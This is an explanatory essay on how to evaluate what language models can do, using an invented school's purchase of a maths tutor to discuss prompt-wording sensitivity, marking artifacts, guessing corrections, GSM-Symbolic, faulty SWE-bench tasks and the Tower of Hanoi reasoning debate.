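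The proposal also leaves the evaluator to choose Q. If a model gets 90% of word problems right and 30% of geometry problems, its average is 78% when four-fifths of the questions are word problems and 42% when four-fifths are geometry. Calling either figure "generality" hides the fact that it depends on the evaluator's choice. An average over Q also gives no reason to expect success on tasks outside Q, whereas a hidden ability, if one exists, would.

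Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide whether a model fails on easy tasks or on hard ones. They therefore propose a further measure, based on the curve ψ(h) of a model's success rate at each level of difficulty h. Generality is now 1/S, where S² is the spread of the successes over difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh.

Here h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by success. If a model solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond it, S² is H³/12. A model with a limit of 5 then has a generality, 1/S, of about 0.31, and one with a limit of 10 has about 0.11. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but it scores as less general, so an evaluator would have to report the difficulty a model can reach alongside 1/S.

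### What it means for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability explains what a capability claim adds to an average. Under their definition, a model can do a task if, given some set of background conditions such as a suitable prompt, its output is reliably correct whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. For convenience, they describe a model whose output is directed at a task as "trying" to do it, without assuming that models have intentions.

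The condition is meant to exclude lucky or coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly but has not shown that it can add. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test is to change the input and observe the output. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but stay the same if "what is 23 + 34" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34". A model following the instruction to output 57 fails the first check.

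They give a real example of the same problem. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that a few crude rules explained most of its success, such as accepting a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples where those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did much worse.

On this account, a broader capability takes more work to establish because the model has to withstand more changes to the questions. Writing numbers out in words takes a question outside the claim that a model can add numbers written in digits, but if the claim is that the model can add, the change is irrelevant and the answer should stay the same. Some changes are hard to classify, and Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that a behavioural test can't distinguish between two abilities that always produce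 the same behaviour.

Their evaluation procedure discards outputs that don't count as attempts at the task. If only 20 of 200 outputs remain and 19 of those are right, the success rate is 95%, but it comes from a small and possibly unusual group of questions. They advise caution in such cases. The school should keep every output, because a wrong explanation is just as bad for a pupil when it doesn't count as an attempt.

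Their general definition requires only that *some* set-up works, which is what matters when assessing misuse. They also allow narrower claims about a particular deployment, where most conditions are fixed, and the school needs a claim of this kind.

### Claiming too little

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers often understate what language systems can do, and that this does harm, as exaggeration does. Worries about exaggeration can make a cautious or negative statement seem safe.

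In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that adding misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test, fooled the best systems but not people. One system's score dropped from 81 to 39 on one version of the altered test. By 2019 a newer model had scored 69 on that version, but researchers went on citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also looked at ten papers analysing language models, chosen at random from a 2021 conference, and found that none studied a model released after the summer of 2019.

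Another kind of underclaiming comes from tests made up of questions that a particular model got wrong. That model must score zero, however good it is, and similar models will probably do badly too. A low score on such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but it does not show how often the model fails in general.

Several of these mistakes also involve making too broad a claim, such as going from "this 2017 system failed on these altered passages" to "neural networks don't understand text." Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it.

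Bowman chose the examples to make a point, so they don't show whether underclaiming is more common than overclaiming. Bowman also accepts that hype is a real problem. The argument that underclaiming does harm is still persuasive. A company that can see its system works has little reason to believe researchers who insist it understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Society will also be badly prepared for more capable systems if experts keep describing the present ones as weaker than they are.

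### When each error has a different cost

Suppose that p is the probability, on the evidence so far, that a claim is true. Let O be the cost of acting on the claim if it is false, and U the cost of failing to act on it if it is true. Acting then costs (1 − p)O on average and not acting costs pU, so acting is cheaper when

p > O / (O + U).

The table applies this rule to the school's purchase and to a developer's test for a dangerous capability. All the figures are invented.

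| | The school's purchase | The dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The program will answer pupils' questions well enough | The model can break into a company's network without help |
| Action if the claim is accepted | Buy the program | Add safeguards and delay release |
| Cost of acting if the claim is false (O) | £20,000 | £1 million |
| Cost of not acting if it is true (U) | £5,000 | £50 million |
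| Acting is cheaper if p is above | 80% | About 2% |
| Probability on the evidence so far (p) | 70% | 10% |
| Average cost of acting | £6,000 | £900,000 |
| Average cost of not acting | £3,500 | £5 million |

The school shouldn't buy the program yet, even though the claim about it is probably true, because overclaiming is the worse mistake in its case. Underclaiming is far worse for the developer, so it should add the safeguards even though the claim about its model is probably false.

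The evaluator should still report the probabilities as 70% and 10%. If the developer's evaluator wrote "the model can break into networks" to justify the safeguards, readers would mistake a precaution for a finding, and a later test showing no such ability would seem to contradict it.

Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that it raises the standard for checking a model against the world. Raji and colleagues quote an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, in which 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom may want at least 99%.

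### How broad a claim to aim for

The decision determines how broad the claim has to be. The school needs a claim only about its own pupils' questions in one harness, while the developer needs one that covers any set-up an attacker could plausibly use. A scientist asking whether training on mathematics also improves legal reasoning has to make claims about constructs, because legal reasoning is itself a construct.

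The costs of the two errors determine how much support the claim needs and the most that further evidence could be worth. The school's best option at the moment is not to buy, which costs it £3,500 on average. A perfect test would remove that cost, so the school shouldn't pay more than £3,500 for any test. By the same reasoning, the developer could justify spending up to £900,000 on one.

The claim determines whether that money would buy enough evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish three inferences: to new cases from the same source, to other problems of a similar kind, and to the broad ability. Ordinary statistics can support the first if the test items are a large enough random sample and were not used to train the model. The other two need further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. If that evidence is unobtainable or doesn't support the assumption, Freiesleben and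 Zezulka advise narrowing the inference and validating it again.

For less than £3,500, the school could probably collect 200 questions from its pupils and pay a teacher to mark the program's answers. No study at that price would settle whether the model can reason mathematically, so the school should limit its claim to its pupils' questions, however they are worded, and test that.

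## Testing whether rewording changes the result

The school wants a claim that holds however its pupils word their questions, but each of the 200 benchmark items has only one wording. An evaluator therefore has to find out how much the score of 140 depends on the wordings the benchmark's author happened to choose.

A model's benchmark score can depend a great deal on the wording and layout of the prompts. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout, such as the spacing, capital letters and separators, and some scores moved by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, and both the scores and the ranking of the models changed. The models in these studies are now old, and researchers disagree about how much of the effect came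 from the models and how much from the way the studies marked their answers.

### Writing and checking the variants

The evaluator should first write down which wordings the claim covers. For the school, these might include casual phrasing, spelling mistakes and sentences in an unusual order, but not questions in French or questions with different numbers. Without this list, the evaluator may be tempted to dismiss any wording the model handles badly as unnatural. The answer format and the harness should stay the same across wordings so that they can't cause any difference in the results.

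Asking pupils to put the problems in their own words would give the most realistic variants, but researchers usually have a language model write them because this is cheaper. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite questions with different sentence structures or tones, such as formal, casual or inquisitive, and discarded any version that shared more than 80% of its words with the original. Variants like these may be tidier than real questions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that paraphrasing by a model might even make a question easier, because it standardises the language.

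Each variant must also keep the meaning of the original. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer from the variant alone. Changing "30 minutes" to "half an hour" passes this check, but changing "8 days" to "72 hours" fails.

This is a sensible test, but a variant can pass it and still change the task. One variant turns a problem about buying fruit into a list of quantities followed by the formula for the total cost. The answer is the same, but the model no longer has to work out what to calculate, which is a large part of what a word problem tests. Another model, Phi-4, failed a variant of a problem about the thickness of four books, replying that it had too little information. The abridged version printed in the paper is a series of questions that gives no thicknesses.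 If the full version also omits them, the checker was wrong and Phi-4's reply was correct.

Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the variants. Faghih and colleagues had people check 1,072 pairs of questions, and these reviewers agreed with the automatic check on about 97% to 98% of them. But even if only 3% of variants are faulty, about a quarter of items with ten variants each will have at least one faulty variant (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%). A person should therefore read the variants of any item on which the model's result changes.

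The model should then answer every item in every wording. If it answered half the items in one wording and half in another, a difference in scores might only mean that one half was harder.

Testing more variants of each problem finds more problems on which a model's result changes. In the experiments by Thakur and colleagues, the result changed from the original on at least one variant for 67.2% of problems. Testing one variant per problem would have found only 30% of these problems, while five would have found 74% and ten 93%. An evaluator who only wants a better average can run far fewer tests. Faghih and colleagues found that, on five of their six benchmarks, testing half the items in two wordings each estimated the average over wordings about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates accuracy. This uses as many prompts as one ordinary run.

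### Why the average is not enough

Suppose the evaluator of the invented model writes a second wording for each of the 200 items, and the model again gets 140 right. The average is 70% and the spread between the two scores is zero, so the wording doesn't seem to matter. Here are the results item by item.

| | Right in wording B | Wrong in wording B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in wording A | 120 | 20 | 140 |
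| Wrong in wording A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model scores 140 on both wordings of the 200-item test, but its result changes on 40 items, with 20 going from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. Two scores of 140 could result from anywhere between 0 and 120 changes, so the evaluator can't work out from the totals how many results changed.

The average is consistent with the claim that the model would answer about 70% of such items correctly in any ordinary wording, but the model does not reliably answer 70% of them, because it got only 120 items, or 60%, right in both wordings. The flips also matter to a teacher who reads through the model's mistakes to find its weak topics, since 20 of the 60 mistakes in wording A disappear in wording B.

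Rewording can leave a model's overall accuracy nearly unchanged while changing its results on many individual items. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing changed the accuracy of six models by at most 2.6 points. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 76.3% to 73.7%. Faghih and colleagues also counted the items whose result depended on the wording. For the median model, these made up 37% of items on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 55% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The median was between 20% and 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and one for calling software tools.

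The share of items whose result changes with rewording grows with the number of variants tested, and so does the drop in score when a model must get every variant right. Thakur and colleagues report that Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wordings of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, but only 38.2% when it had to get every variant of a problem right. Their benchmarks averaged about 20 variants per problem. A model with an independent 97% chance on each of 20 variants would get all of them right only 54% of the time. The chance that two randomly chosen wordings of an item give different results is a fairer figure for comparing studies, because adding variants doesn't push it up.

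An evaluator comparing models should also report whether rewording changes their order. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though this counts even a swap between two nearly equal models. The overall order is much more stable. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they put every pair in the same order. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, reports values above 0.9 across 264,761 paraphrased questions. Faghih and colleagues found values of 0.90 to 0.99 when comparing rankings based on the original wording with rankings based on the average over wordings.

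Rewording rarely makes a weak model look better than a strong one, but it can decide between close rivals. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points, and found that about half the pairs changed order depending on whether a model had to succeed on all five wordings or only one. On the tool-calling benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini had almost the same average as the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five were required and 6.8 points behind when one was enough. A school whose pupils get one answer and trust it should prefer GPT-5.4-Mini, while a programmer who can check each output and try again might prefer Qwen-3 1.7B.

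### True performance, wording and noise

Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson proposed a simple model of the problem in 2025 and developed it in a position paper, *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026). It divides the observed result on item i into three parts:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here φᵢ is the observed result, θᵢ is the model's true performance on the item, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random noise. Jo and Wilson also assume that wording effects average to zero over all natural wordings of an item, so true performance equals average performance over those wordings.

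With one wording per item, the evaluator can't separate true performance, θᵢ, from the effect of the wording, s(xᵢ). Suppose the invented model attempts an item many times with the printed wording and solves it in 90% of runs. Repetition averages out the noise but shows only that θᵢ + s(xᵢ) = 0.9. True performance could be 0.9 with no wording effect, or 0.6 with a wording that adds 0.3, and more runs with the same wording can't show which. Testing four more wordings might. If the model solves those in 50%, 55%, 60% and 45% of runs, the average over all five is 60%, and the printed wording was unusually easy for the model.

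Adding more items, each in only one wording, doesn't necessarily average out the effects of wording. Wordings that raise the score and wordings that lower it would cancel out over 200 items if each were a random draw from all the natural ways to ask the question. But a benchmark's author usually writes all the items in a similar style, so many of the wordings may shift the score in the same direction.

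Jo and Wilson tested seven open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the score on the original wording was biased, meaning that it differed from the estimate over many rewordings, by as much as 15 percentage points. This is good evidence that the original and new wordings were not interchangeable, but weaker evidence about true performance, because that inference depends on the new wordings resembling what people would naturally write. If the generated rewordings are unusually awkward, they are the source of the bias.

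The extra wordings also complicate the margin of error. Testing 200 items in five wordings yields 1,000 answers, and treating them as 1,000 separate items would give a margin of about three points. But if the model gets the same items right in every wording, the extra answers add no information about how it would do on other items, and the margin is still about six points. Jo and Wilson avoid this mistake with a *clustered bootstrap*. They draw items at random with replacement, keeping all the wordings of an item together, and average the results. They repeat this many times and calculate the margin from the variation among the averages.

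That leaves the noise. A model that answers differently each time will appear sensitive to wording even if it isn't, so the evaluator should also run the same wording more than once. If the model has probability p of solving an item in one wording and q in another, and the runs are independent, then

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

The first bracket is the chance that two runs in different wordings disagree about whether the item is solved. The second is the average chance that two runs in the same wording disagree. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise, and the result is zero only if the wording makes no difference.

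Faghih and colleagues made this comparison for four models on three benchmarks, with seven wordings per item and five runs of each. Results differed more often between wordings than between repeated runs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so its results had little room to vary. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's results differed 6.6% of the time between repeated runs and 17.2% of the time between wordings. This 10.6-point gap would appear if about a tenth of the items went from always right in one wording to always wrong in the other, and the rest didn't change.

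Repeating a single wording makes a model look more reliable than it is. When Faghih and colleagues tested models five times on each item, the share of items a model got right all five times was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower with five different wordings than with one wording repeated.

### How sensitive newer models are

Jo and Wilson also tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both from 2025, on two tasks. The original scores were off by at most 8 points, less than the worst case for the small open models. The typical deviation between wordings of a single item was 0 to 30 points, compared with 10 to 50 for the small models. Wording therefore affected the larger models' scores less, but still substantially.

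Romanou and colleagues tested stronger models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Kind of alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
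| Extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Paraphrasing the questions barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score, but damaged spelling and missing words lowered it by several points. The first row is probably the most important for a school, because pupils misspell things. In a check of the altered questions, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information, which suggests the questions were still answerable. Three experts also labelled a sample of the questions with typos and other damage to words.

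The figures probably exaggerate the typical effect, because each one is for the worst alteration of its kind. Romanou and colleagues also ran each model only once, so some of the apparent damage may be noise. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, but asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss under word-level damage only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Developers have since released stronger models, and the figures for these two may not apply to them.

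Thakur and colleagues argue that rewording helps weak models and hurts strong ones, so sensitivity changes direction as models improve rather than fading. In their tests of eight open models, the balance between losses and gains correlated strongly with the original score (r = 0.98). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that scores 94.8% on the original wordings can gain at most 5.2 points from new ones but can lose as many as 94.8. The same pattern would appear even if rewording disturbed strong and weak models equally. The finding is a good reason to expect a high score on one wording to fall when a model has to succeed on all of them, but it doesn't show that better models are more sensitive to rewording.

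### When the marking causes the difference

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. A program that looks for an exact phrase will reject a correct answer that is worded differently, and a new prompt may change how the model phrases its answers without changing whether they are right.

In *log-likelihood scoring*, a common method for multiple-choice tests, the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and counts the most probable one as its choice, instead of having the model write an answer. A correct option with unfamiliar wording can therefore lose to a wrong one with familiar wording, even if the model has learned the fact.

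Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and how the answer was requested but not the content of the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2, a small open model, scored between 25% and 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged them, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The same change in scoring raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

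This comparison changes the model's task as well as the marking method, because the model writes an answer in one case and only rates the options in the other. The mathematics benchmark MATH is a cleaner test because the model wrote its answers under both methods. The marking program, which could recognise equal expressions written differently, gave rankings about as stable as the judge's (0.959 and 0.965). The quality of the marking therefore seems to matter more than whether a language model does it.

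Janeiro and colleagues found further evidence that marking can create a difference in scores. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both had seen the same facts. On the easier ARC questions, log-likelihood scoring put the English model 5.3 points ahead. When both models wrote their own answers, the gap nearly disappeared, with scores of 33.1% and 33.2%. Those scores were low partly because of another strict marking rule, which required answers to match the reference exactly.

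Rigid marking explains large swings in the average better than it explains flips, where the verdict on a single question changes with the wording. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same across all 12 for 73% of the questions, which they take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But even with human marking, the verdict changed at least once for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Faghih and colleagues also found many flips, although they used judges for open-ended answers and symbolic checking for mathematics. So rigid marking can make a model's overall score look unstable when it isn't, but the verdicts on particular questions often do depend on wording.

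An evaluator can find out which flips came from the marking by keeping the model's full answers and marking them again. In the invented test, someone would reread both answers to each of the 40 items that flipped, without knowing which wording each answer came from. Suppose that on 16 of those items the model worked out the right number both times but once wrote the number instead of the option's letter. The marking then caused 16 of the 40 flips. The evaluator should also reread the answers to the 40 items marked wrong in both wordings, because an item becomes a new flip if only one of its two answers turns out to be right. Running each wording twice then shows how many of the remaining flips are noise.

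Whether the 16 formatting failures count against the model depends on what the school will do with its answers. A pupil who reads "12" instead of "C" still gets the answer. But if the school's software needs the letter to record a mark, the pupil gets a wrong mark, and the failure should count.

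## Changing the answer format or the structure of the problem

Rewording a question doesn't change its answer options, its numbers or the steps of its solution. The school's pupils will ask questions that differ from the benchmark's in all three, because they won't give the tutoring program four options and each week's homework has different problems. An evaluator can alter the benchmark items in the same ways, but a lower score on the altered items can have several causes, some unrelated to the model's mathematical ability.

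### Three kinds of change

Suppose one of the 200 items is "Ann buys 4 tickets at £6 each. How much does she pay?", with the answer choices £10, £20, £24 and £64.

The evaluator can change the answer format by reordering the options, removing them, or replacing £24 with "none of the others". The mathematics stays the same, so the evaluator only has to argue that anyone who can solve the problem can answer in the new way. That is clearly true of reordering. Removing the options works for the ticket problem but not for "Which of these numbers is closest to 300?", which makes no sense without them. With "none of the others", the model has to reject three wrong answers, which is easy if it has worked out £24 but hard if it only looks for the most plausible option. The evaluator should also make "none of the others" a wrong option in some items, or a model could get full marks by always choosing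 it.

*Surface values* are the names and numbers in a problem. Replacing the name Ann with Bea needs almost no justification, but an evaluator who changes the numbers has to argue that the new ones are no harder to work with. For example, finding the total cost of seventeen tickets at £6.85 each requires the same operation as for four tickets at £6, with harder arithmetic.

A change of *structure* alters the steps of the solution. The new item might be "Ann paid £24 for 4 tickets. How much did each one cost?", or the evaluator might add a discount on every third ticket. The evaluator then needs a theory of the construct that explains why the same ability should solve both versions. If the construct is "school mathematics", a syllabus that teaches multiplication and division together might be enough. A low score on problems outside the original item-writing rules counts against the claim that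 the model can reason mathematically, but not against the claim that it would answer about 70% of new items written to those rules.

### What guessing explains

If a model solves a share k of the items and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. For a score of 70%,

k = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60.

In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) use the same correction to compare tests with different numbers of options.

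The invented model's score could therefore drop from 140 to 120 when the options are removed, even if its mathematical ability is unchanged. Because guesses can be lucky or unlucky, guessing could explain any score between about 110 and 130 without options, but not a score of 90.

The "none of the others" version still has four options, so a model that guesses blindly on 80 items should get about 20 of them right and score about 140. Fewer lucky guesses therefore can't explain a drop in the score.

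The correction is accurate only if the model guesses blindly. If the model can rule out two wrong options on every item it can't solve, it will guess right on half of those items, and a score of 70% means it solves only 40% of the items. Whether 70% is misleading depends on the construct, since noticing that £64 is far too much for four £6 tickets is arguably a mathematical skill.

Other cues are unrelated to the construct. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using only features such as word counts, word pairs and readability. These classifiers can't reason about law or causation, yet on several benchmarks they predicted the correct answers well above chance. Some language models also did better on the items the classifiers got right, as they would if they relied on the same cues. The pattern was inconsistent, and Pacchiardi and colleagues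 call their evidence inconclusive. Subtracting the score expected from blind guessing would not remove such an advantage.

### New names and numbers

The best-known test of surface values is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It took 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled in each template 50 times. This produced 50 versions of the same 100-question test, which the researchers ran on 25 models. They also wrote versions with extra clauses that lengthen the calculation, and others with a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

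| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead reproduced steps from their training data.

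The extra clauses are weak evidence for this because they make the problems harder. For example, they add a second price change and a discount on large bills to a question about the price of a phone call. People also make more mistakes on longer problems.

Questions with irrelevant clauses added are better evidence. One question asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. But some of these questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the question is about the food that remains.

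The statistics behind the headline result are also disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 new scores, although a score of 88 out of 100 has a margin of error of about six points. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the open models with a method that allows templates to differ in difficulty. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once the paper accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

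A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed, especially with only 100 original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on average scores: they expect a model that truly understands a problem to solve it again after the names change, and Gemma 2 9B didn't always do so. This is a fair objection to calling the model reliable, but it is less convincing as proof that the model can't reason, because people make slips too. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe people would very rarely slip on these problems, but they offer no measurements.

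These results are weak evidence about today's leading models. Even in 2024, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed when the names and numbers in the problems did. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and GSM-Symbolic scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find.

*An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on 256 syllogisms in four surface forms, asking it to judge whether the statements in each could all be true together. GPT-5 got 255 right when the syllogisms used ordinary words and all 256 when they used long random symbols, so this change hardly affected its verdicts. It also had to draw a diagram for each syllogism, and *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) reports that 25 of the correct verdicts on random symbols came with a wrong explanation. The wrong diagrams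 may come from faulty reasoning, but they may also come from difficulty with drawing diagrams, which is a separate skill.

### Stable rankings and falling scores

Paul distinguishes two claims that people base on leaderboards. One is that a method beats another, which requires only a test that ranks methods consistently. The other is about what a model can do, and it has to hold beyond the benchmark. Paul predicts that variants with the same structure will preserve rankings, but that scores will collapse on variants with a new structure.

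Paul found that paraphrasing barely changes rankings, which supports the first prediction. Rankings were less stable in *AlienBench* (2026), where models invent alien creatures, with a median rank correlation of 0.75 between wordings.

As evidence for the second prediction, Paul points to lower scores on successor benchmarks that have a new structure. Scores dropped from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, but the rankings stayed the same. The drop from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 was much larger, from 84.6% to 0.37%, though newer models have since done far better.

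*On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* explains why rankings can stay the same when scores change. If a faulty answer key lowers every model's score by ten points, the models' order stays the same. But if some models have seen the test questions and others haven't, the order can change too. Schmon concludes in *Measuring the Ruler* that evaluators have to validate a benchmark separately for each system, because the same score can support different conclusions about models with different training. In Paul's example, two models both scored 100% but differed about fortyfold in sensitivity to paraphrase.

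The lower scores are harder to interpret than the stable rankings. A model may have relied on features of the old items that the new ones lack, which would be a failure of invariance. But the new items may also be harder, be broken, or require something outside the construct.

### When the items are broken

Each SWE-bench task gives a model a description of a problem in a real software project, and hidden tests check whether the model's code solves it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these 138 tasks consistently in 64 runs. The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.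 Another task's description covered one bug, but its tests checked for three.

Models can sometimes pass faulty tasks, even though such tasks should limit the highest possible score. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which leaves at most 418 sound ones, or 83.6% of the benchmark. A model that scores 93.9% must therefore have passed at least 50 of the faulty tasks. Memorization is a likely reason, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could reproduce the original fix for one task from a short hint.

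OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the others.

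Some of these faults raise scores. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. By the time of the audit, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, even though only about 70% of the tasks were sound.

The 16-point drop from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro in Paul's comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much the new structure mattered. Memorization probably inflated the Verified score, and faulty tests pushed the Pro score both up and down.

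### When the new version demands something extra

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

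Shojaee and colleagues required models to list every move in a puzzle. The models' accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and near that point they began to write less reasoning instead of more. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that some of the puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people whenever there were more than three pairs. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore carry at most five pairs across, so every model was bound to fail with six or more. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

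Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers. A model writes text in small chunks called tokens, and each move takes about ten. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or roughly 328,000 tokens, while the models could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The token limit can't explain the earlier failures, because models began to fail at about eight disks, which take 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short, since some outputs mentioned avoiding excessive length. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, found no truncated answers, and concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

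A longer list of moves also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 31 moves without error in 73% of attempts but 255 moves in only 8%. Its accuracy would fall sharply even though it handled each move equally well in both puzzles.

Lawsen's version removes the long list of moves, but it also changes the task, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may remember the program. Shojaee and colleagues ran a more informative check by giving the models the algorithm. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size, which suggests that they struggled to carry out a long procedure, whether or not they could have found it themselves. The study supports the claim that these models, from early 2025, could not reliably write out hundreds of moves, but it does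 not show that they couldn't reason.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish between *performance*, what someone does on a test, and *competence*, the underlying ability. A person who knows a language well may still stumble over a sentence when tired. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to AI. He argued that a machine may fail because of a limitation unrelated to the ability being tested, and that researchers should test people and machines under comparable limitations before concluding that their abilities differ.

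When Długosz and colleagues changed the layout of the worked examples in their mathematics prompts, Llama 3 8B, a small model, became much less accurate and returned many empty answers. They suggest that it could not follow an unfamiliar layout and solve the problem at the same time. If so, its score with the new layout understates its mathematical ability.

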